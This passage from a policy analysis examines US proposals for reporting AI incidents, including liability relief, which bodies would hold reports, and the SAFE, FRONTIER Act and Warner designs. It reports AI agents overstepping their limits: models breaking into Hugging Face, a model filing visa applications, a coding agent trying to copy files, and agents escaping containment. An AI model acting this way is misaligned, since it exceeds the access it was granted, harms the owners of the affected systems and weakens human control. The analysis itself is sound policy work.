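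An anonymous official gave a different emphasis, according to *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. In this account, task force officials urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer so that AI companies would report serious incidents. They argued that the old standards for regulatory action over cybersecurity incidents may be outdated and may discourage companies from sharing important information. The site presented this as a reversal of October's warning to developers.

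A third account comes from a newsletter by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised on 23 November. In this account, the relief is for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. Agencies would give at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, and infrastructure operators would get stronger protection from punitive action. The task force also wanted clearer incident-reporting rules with less overlap.

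The relief was most likely meant for companies that suffer attacks. The official statement treated developers' reports as a separate item, and the newsletter, which also mentions the 12-month period, applies it to companies affected by attacks. Federal agencies also have more to waive for infrastructure operators, many of which can face penalties under federal safety or security rules for their industries. No comparable set of federal safety rules covers AI developers. But the anonymous official's account refers directly to AI companies, and some officials may have wanted the relief to cover them too.

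The difference would decide who benefits:

| Company that reports | Relief for companies attacked | Relief for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| An electricity supplier hacked by an AI agent | Covered | Not covered |
| An AI developer whose own servers are hacked | Covered | Covered |
| OpenAI, after its models broke into Hugging Face | Not covered | Covered |
| Anthropic, after its model filed visa applications | Not covered | Covered if these count as security incidents |
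| A developer whose network rule stopped its coding agent | Not covered | Uncertain, because it was a near miss |

On the more likely reading, the recommendation would leave out most events that the federal practices call control incidents, including those that appear only in a developer's own logs.

### What the recommendation can bind

None of the three accounts names an agency that accepted the recommendation. An agency that accepted it could decline to bring certain cases, as the FAA and EPA do under their written policies. Those policies set out in advance which violations qualify and what a company must do. A recommendation made in a closed meeting gives a company much less to rely on if an agency later decides to penalise the company.

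The meaning of the 12 months is also unclear. Suppose agencies adopt the idea in January 2027 and a company reports a breach in March. If the protection permanently covers breaches reported during the 12 months, no agency could ever penalise the company for that breach. If agencies only hold off on penalties for a year, one of them could open a case in January 2028, using the company's own report as evidence. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty, so the company could face one until March 2032, more than three years into the next presidential term. A company's lawyers would have to assume the second meaning until an agency committed in writing to the first.

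Even a written commitment would bind only the agency that made it, and a new administration could withdraw it. Protection from "regulatory liability" would not normally stop a criminal prosecution. According to Eastland, Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. The commitment also would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. California sued OpenAI four days after the meeting, relying partly on what the company had told state investigators.

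Congress could go further, as it did in CIRCIA, which also limits how state governments and private plaintiffs can use a report. Without a statute, the federal government can protect developers only from action by its own agencies, and developers may worry more about a jury trial.

The administration's reliance on liability also makes relief harder to justify. A regulator that inspects companies and sets safety rules can give up some penalties and still control them in other ways. If liability is the main federal tool for making AI safe, limiting it weakens that tool. Leaving private lawsuits alone would preserve much of the deterrent, but also much of the fear that discourages candid reports.

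### Did officials punish disclosure?

These events can look like punishment for candour. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, and within a day the White House used the case to threaten the whole industry. The FTC then sought testimony from Anthropic's executives. A rival that found similar behaviour in its own tests and kept quiet would have avoided that attention, at least for a while. Arnold and Llerena saw the same disadvantage from disclosure for OpenAI after it spoke publicly about Hugging Face.

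The timing of the disclosures supports a different reading, that developers came under pressure because they disclosed late. The force's statement criticised delay and failure to fix problems, not disclosure. The Philadelphia police had reason to object when they learned in October that a tip from July was false. Anthropic was not the only company to report late. According to The Express Tribune, AI companies often waited weeks or months to disclose that agents had escaped control, and in some cases did so only after independent researchers had discovered it. Treating such disclosures leniently could have taught developers that they lost nothing by waiting.

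The FTC's subpoenas are also weak evidence that officials punished Anthropic for its October disclosure, because the agency began investigating in the summer. The demand for testimony came after the disclosure, but people at other companies received similar demands. OpenAI's July statement about Hugging Face might have prompted the investigation, though that breach was already public and the FTC could hardly have ignored it.

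The second reading fits the dates and the wording better. The episode may still have made developers less candid, because other companies will judge by what happened to Anthropic, not by what officials intended. The force threatened developers that report late but offered nothing to those that report promptly. Denmark's aviation law deters late reporting and rewards prompt reporting by making immunity depend on how soon a report is made. The October cases cannot show how US officials would treat a developer that found a problem and reported it within days.

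Continued disclosures by Anthropic would not settle the question either. In late October the company filed to sell shares to the public, and companies that do so must tell investors about significant risks. A privately held rival may therefore lack some of Anthropic's reasons for publishing its incidents.

### Who could hold protected reports

The FAA had NASA receive pilots' reports, which made the reports more credible because NASA understood aviation but could not discipline anyone. No federal body is in quite the same position for AI.

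The closest is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department that tests models before release. It has technical staff and is not primarily an enforcement agency. But the Associated Press found that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). Informal reporting does not necessarily mean passing a developer's data to an enforcer, but the White House task force includes the FTC chairman, so a developer would want a legal barrier between the centre and the task force before giving a frank account of a failure. In the NHS Safety Thermometer scheme, an official promise did not reassure staff who suspected that managers would use the data to assign blame.

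The NSA also tests models and has experience keeping information secret. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' abilities. The NSA would then decide which models count as "covered frontier models" (Defense One, 2026). Classification would protect a developer's data from competitors and the public. It would also make it hard for outsiders to see whether the agency was overlooking known dangers, which is when regulatory capture is hardest to detect.

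CISA has the most relevant legal experience, since Congress chose it to receive protected reports under CIRCIA, but the White House left it out of the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The reporting system Michael is designing may also send information elsewhere, and CIRCIA would not protect a report that does not reach CISA.

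Secrecy about the federal testing programme makes all three harder to assess. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the new process remained confidential even though it could influence how companies develop AI. The test for deciding which models are covered was due on 1 August. The White House later said it had finished the framework on time but did not disclose its contents or reviewers, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

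Trade secrets and the risk of helping an attacker can justify keeping a developer's test results secret, but they seldom justify hiding the rules on who may see the results and what they may do with them. Pilots can rely on the FAA's penalty waiver only because the agency publishes the conditions for it. A developer asked to share near misses with CAISSI or the NSA would likewise need to know what rules would apply, as would anyone judging whether the developer was getting too much protection.

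Private auditors may soon hold some of this data as well. On 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have signed a non-binding safety accord with the administration. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways, as Anthropic's did. The report does not mention liability relief.

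Auditors could find incidents that a developer missed or chose not to report. But the developer will hire them, and their findings will not be protected from an FTC subpoena or a court order unless some other law protects them. A developer that fears how others might use the findings could give its auditor a narrow task, such as checking that controls exist, without asking how often they have failed.

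## Proposals for a protected reporting channel for AI developers

No US law yet creates a protected channel for frontier developers' incident reports, but companies and members of Congress have designed several. An alliance of technology companies has drafted rules for an exchange called SAFE, and the largest developers already share some safety information among themselves. A House bill and a Senate bill would have parts of the Commerce Department collect reports. All four designs rely mainly on confidentiality, but keeping a report confidential does not settle what a regulator or plaintiff could do with it.

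### The designs and their status

The Open Secure AI Alliance has more than 120 member organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. It published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face helped write the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The alliance was still inviting comments on the draft in September, according to its home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*.

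The developers' own arrangement is older. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements at member companies but describes none of them.

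In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours and would replace state rules on incident reporting, transparency and audits. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. In early September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

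The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Democrat Mark Warner, would create a voluntary reporting channel at NIST, the federal standards agency. It has not become law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE | FRONTIER Act | Warner bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
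| Who holds the reports | Member companies | An exchange that its participants govern | A new Commerce Department official | NIST |
| Must developers report? | No | Yes, if they join | Yes | No |
| What the channel covers | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Unauthorised access, data breaches and some near misses | Critical safety incidents | Events that materially increase a safety or security risk |
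| Main protection | Members may use the information only for safety and security | Confidential handling | Confidential handling | Public-records exemption, and no waiver of existing privileges |
| What the public sees | Whatever members choose to publish | Shared lessons and some reports by members | Developers' safety frameworks | A database of anonymised incidents |

### One channel or several

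Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. A system for learning might invite the people responsible for a mistake to report it voluntarily, but they are unlikely to report it to someone who can fine them. Wei and Heim conclude that a government with both goals may need several systems, each with one purpose. For example, it could create a voluntary exchange for learning, like the FAA's, and a separate channel for citizens' reports that could lead to an audit.

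The review compares how industries built their systems but does not measure how well each one worked. Combined systems are rare, which suggests that designers avoid them but does not prove that they fail. American air traffic controllers filed far more reports with a programme the FAA helped to run than they had sent directly to NASA.

A second reason to have several channels is that different people notice different things. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent. With AI agents, the victim may notice an incident first. Hugging Face disclosed its breach five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

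A regulator can also use the overlap between channels to estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose developers report 60 incidents in a year and victims report 30, with 20 reported by both. Developers have then reported two-thirds of the incidents that victims reported. If they report the same share of all incidents, there were about 90, and since the two channels together found 70, about 20 went unreported. The estimate fails if developers are more likely to report incidents that victims have already noticed, which seems probable. It also doesn't cover near misses that have no victim, so a regulator would still need inspections or candid developers to learn about those.

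The Frontier Model Forum also wants separate channels. It argues that voluntary sharing usually suits near misses better than mandatory reporting, because a broad duty to report would hide serious cases among trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. It adds that telling other companies about a problem should not trigger a duty to tell the government.

The Forum speaks for the companies that would have to file the reports, so it has an interest in keeping that duty narrow. Its concern about discouraging early warnings is still reasonable. But if sharing never led to a report, six developers could know about a dangerous weakness that no government had heard of. In nuclear power, INPO makes sure the NRC learns of any violation a plant fails to report. The Forum could adopt a similar rule for incidents that the law already requires developers to report, and keep other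 near misses confidential.

The legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis has argued for separating incident reporting from liability under the EU's AI Act. The EU could send reports on general-purpose models to a body outside the Commission, or it could let the Commission's AI Office keep receiving them and forbid their use to establish blame, as the EU's aviation regulation does. The second option would be simpler to set up. The Commission could still test models and demand documents, but developers would have to trust officials to ignore what they had read.

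### Who would hold the reports

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once reported his own airspace mistake to NASA. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he objects that SAFE has no comparable public body to hold the reports. SAFE's draft would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers". The drafters promise independent governance in which no single vendor controls the findings, but that does more to protect companies from one another than to protect the public from them as a group.

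SAFE also lacks the participants it most needs. OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance, Cybersecurity Dive noted, although the proposal followed incidents involving their models. If they joined, they would be reporting their failures to an exchange partly designed by a company that OpenAI's models had attacked.

Under the FRONTIER Act, reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the same official would write the rules and license the private organisations that assess developers. The Secretary of Commerce, who would appoint this official, could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The arrangement resembles the FAA's first reporting programme, in 1975, which pilots distrusted despite its broad amnesty.

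NIST is closer to NASA because it is mainly a technical agency, but Warner's bill would give it a role in enforcement. Companies would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, and NIST's director would have to notify the Attorney General if a company failed to do so. The fine would be at least $100,000 a day, after a seven-day chance to comply. The referrals would concern missed testing, not incident reports, so the conflict is smaller than at the Commerce Department under the House bill. Developers would still find it easier to trust NIST if another agency made the referrals.

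### Which incidents count

The FRONTIER Act would make more incidents reportable than the state laws. California requires a report on loss of control only if it causes a death or injury, but the sponsors' summary of the federal bill lists loss of control without that condition. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach. It is less clear whether a developer would have to report the coding agent that tried and failed to copy files, because the developer could argue that the network rule kept the agent under control.

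SAFE would explicitly cover some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three kinds of incident that members would have to report: an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and believing an environment was simulated does not remove the duty to report. This rule would cover many of the recent test failures, in which models meant to stay in a practice environment acted on real systems.

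Near misses, in which an agent tests a boundary and fails, may be the most useful incidents to report because they show other companies what to guard against before an agent succeeds. An ordinary software flaw can have an identifier and a patch, but Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that an agent's misuse of access may have neither, and that nobody publishes the near misses (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

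Warner's bill also covers incidents that cause no actual harm. It defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases the risk" of danger to life, health, property or the environment, and lets companies, researchers and civil society groups report suspected or confirmed incidents. NIST would have 180 days to publish examples of what "materially increases" means. Similar wording in California's law lets developers argue that no report is due, but vagueness matters less in a voluntary channel because nobody faces a penalty for misjudging whether an event qualifies.

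### What the protection is worth

SAFE would ask the most of companies and give them the least legal protection. Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, warn customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours, and send the exchange a confidential report within four business days. They would also preserve the agent's prompts, actions, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that the software an agent works through could serve as its flight recorder.

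Airlines hand over flight recorder data under rules that limit its use in enforcement. SAFE has no such rules, and its draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* concludes that a plaintiff could demand the records a company had kept to help others learn. A SAFE member would be like the developer in Arlen's model that monitors closely without protection and so supplies more of the evidence against itself.

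The alliance hopes that the habit of sharing information in cybersecurity will overcome this problem, and Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But that habit developed around technical details of attacks, which reveal far less about the sharer's own mistakes than a record of how a company lost control of its agent. The companies with the most to lose have not joined.

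The Forum's agreement limits how members may use one another's information. A member can use it to improve its safeguards or tests, for instance, but not to build a better product. This contractual restriction addresses the fear of competitors, but it cannot bind a regulator or a court.

Warner's bill would exempt reports from federal, state, local and tribal public-records laws. Sharing a document with NIST would not waive any privilege the document already has. That would help a developer whose lawyers had prepared a privileged analysis, but it would not make an ordinary incident log privileged. The reporting section does not bar the use of reports for enforcement.

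PolicyRisk describes how the FRONTIER Act would give immunity to the licensed organisations that assess developers. People generally could not sue these organisations over the harms they assess, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill would also exempt their assessment reports from the Freedom of Information Act. Immunity may persuade them to take on work in which one missed fault could otherwise bankrupt them, but it also gives them less reason to be careful. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, developers would have a confidential way to report incidents, but confidentiality would not by itself stop the government from acting on what they reported.

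NASA's system lists what cancels its protection, including crimes and accidents. These proposals mostly don't need such a list because they offer so little protection. Their confidentiality ends when a court orders disclosure or, under SAFE, when a member publishes its own account. If Congress added immunity for developers, it would need to settle questions these proposals don't raise, such as whether a developer that reports late, or reports the same fault twice, keeps its protection.

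### What the public would learn

Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* notes that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release. A confidential channel might give a regulator more of this information without making it available to anyone else.

Under SAFE, members would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days and an update on repairs within 90. The 30-day deadline applies only where publication is appropriate, and it is subject to legal and security limits that a cautious lawyer could read broadly. Accascina proposes a stricter rule under which reports would stay confidential but their lessons would become public by default. Exceptions would be narrow, time-limited and open to review. The company could correct errors and point out dangers, but it could not decide alone whether publication was safe.

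Warner's bill comes closest to this. NIST would review each report, identify what caused the incident and decide whether to add it to a public database. NIST would have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident, but the bill does not give the developer a veto. The database would have to anonymise "those affected", which clearly includes victims but less clearly includes the company whose model caused the harm. A developer might hesitate to report until NIST clarified this.

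### Buying immunity, and evidence for victims

In a comment on Accascina's essay, Justin Philip Flores argued that pilots file reports because reporting gives them limited immunity, and that lawmakers would struggle to offer AI companies the same immunity after a summer of containment failures. Flores added that controllers can see an aircraft on radar whether or not the pilot reports, whereas an AI body would know only what companies chose to reveal. Accascina conceded the point but replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record.

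The objection is strong against any plan that offers immunity before anyone can check what developers disclose. SAFE and Warner's bill avoid it by offering no immunity, but this gives developers little reason to report what they could hide. The FRONTIER Act instead requires developers to report. Its annual audits of large developers might catch some that stay silent, which would encourage candour more than the requirement alone. The required report could still be about as short as California's, since the bill leaves further details to later rules.

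SAFE would help victims the most. It would have given Hugging Face a right to prompt notice and required OpenAI to preserve the records Hugging Face needed for a lawsuit. Developers might avoid SAFE because of these same requirements. Warner's bill would not take evidence away from victims, who could still ask a court for the developer's own logs. The Forum's agreement has no obvious benefit for victims who are not members.

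The US hospital law leaves the facts open to courts and makes a later analysis of causes privileged. None of these designs divides records this way. SAFE could not create that division, because a private body cannot bind a court, but Congress could add it to either bill. If developers also had to keep complete logs outside the protected file, victims would lose access only to the frank analysis.

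### Employees and companies

The designs mainly protect companies. An engineer whose employer joined SAFE would gain no protection from dismissal and might be more exposed, because members must preserve records of human interventions in the agent's work. The Forum's agreement is between companies. Warner's bill would accept reports from private organisations and academic researchers, but the section that creates the channel does not mention a developer's employees or forbid retaliation against them.

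The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public use its confidential channel, so an engineer could report an incident without the employer's consent. But the sponsors left out the whistleblower protection that an earlier discussion draft had included. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group ARI criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of its rules.

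The omission could leave some employees worse off than they are now. California's ban on retaliation is part of SB 53, one of the state laws the federal bill is meant to displace. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, welcomed replacing state standards with uniform national ones, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. If a court decided that the ban was part of California's reporting rules, an engineer who told the government about a concealed incident could lose that protection, while the organisation that audited the developer would gain immunity from most lawsuits.
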